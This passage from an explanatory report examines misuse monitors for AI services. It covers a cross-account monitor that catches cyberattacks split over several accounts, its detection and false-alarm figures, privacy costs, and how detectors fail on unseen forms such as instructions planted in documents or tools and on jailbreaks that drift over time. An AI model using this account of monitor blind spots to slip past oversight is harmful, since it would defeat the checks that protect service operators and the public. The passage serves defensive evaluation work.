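Several of the researchers behind BSD have since built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. If one request looks very suspicious, or a group contains enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

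The researchers mixed cyberattacks spread over several accounts with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false alarm if it contained any refusal.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
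| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

When catching 85.0% of attacks, a monitor that could look across accounts raised fewer than half as many false alarms as one that couldn't. Its false alarm rate was still high, at 4.30%, which would mean wrongful refusals in about 1,170 of 27,200 harmless conversations. The advantage also narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a real service would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The harmless traffic came from coding and web agents and may have included few security professionals doing legitimate work, who would be the hardest users to tell from attackers.

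Brown and colleagues also report that their monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier. Among the slowest detections, the number of harmful steps before a flag fell from 37.2 to 25.4. Some of this improvement comes from counting missed attacks as lasting to the end, since the two monitors compared caught different shares of attacks (68.3% and 85.0%). The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

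### What monitoring can't see

Grouping requests across accounts makes opening a new account less useful, but it works only if the requests remain similar enough to link. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide the evidence and partly complete a task.

It can't link requests sent to different companies either, and a model running on the student's own computer leaves no record with any company. Companies could share data about suspicious users, but that would also share the conversations of many innocent people.

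Privacy is a problem even within one company. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance. A monitor that works across accounts has to keep some users' conversations and compare them with other people's, so a reviewer may read a student's innocent question because it resembles a stranger's. When misuse is rare, most people whose conversations reach a reviewer will have done nothing wrong. A test report should therefore include how many users the monitor flags, how long it keeps their messages and who reads them.

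### Testing on forms the protection hasn't seen

A protection may also learn to recognise the particular variants in its training data. RefusEU keeps its test questions separate from its training questions, but both come from the same collection, so good results may not carry over to requests that people write themselves. Monitors can be just as specialised. When Gemma judged the tasks with the whole history, its AUC was 0.960 on decomposition but only 0.521, close to guessing, when the harmful instructions came from a document or tool instead of the user.

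Attacks also change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained only on the first month of data later caught 98.0% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while one retrained every week caught 99.8%. The detector that wasn't retrained missed about ten times as many attacks, but that ratio is very rough because the 98.0% figure has an uncertainty of two percentage points.

To check for this, testers can leave some forms out of training. The school could train its guard on English paraphrases and Tamil translations, then test it on Welsh translations and on questions written by students who had never seen the training data. If the guard did well only on the forms used in its training, the school would know that the guard had learned those forms rather than the restriction.
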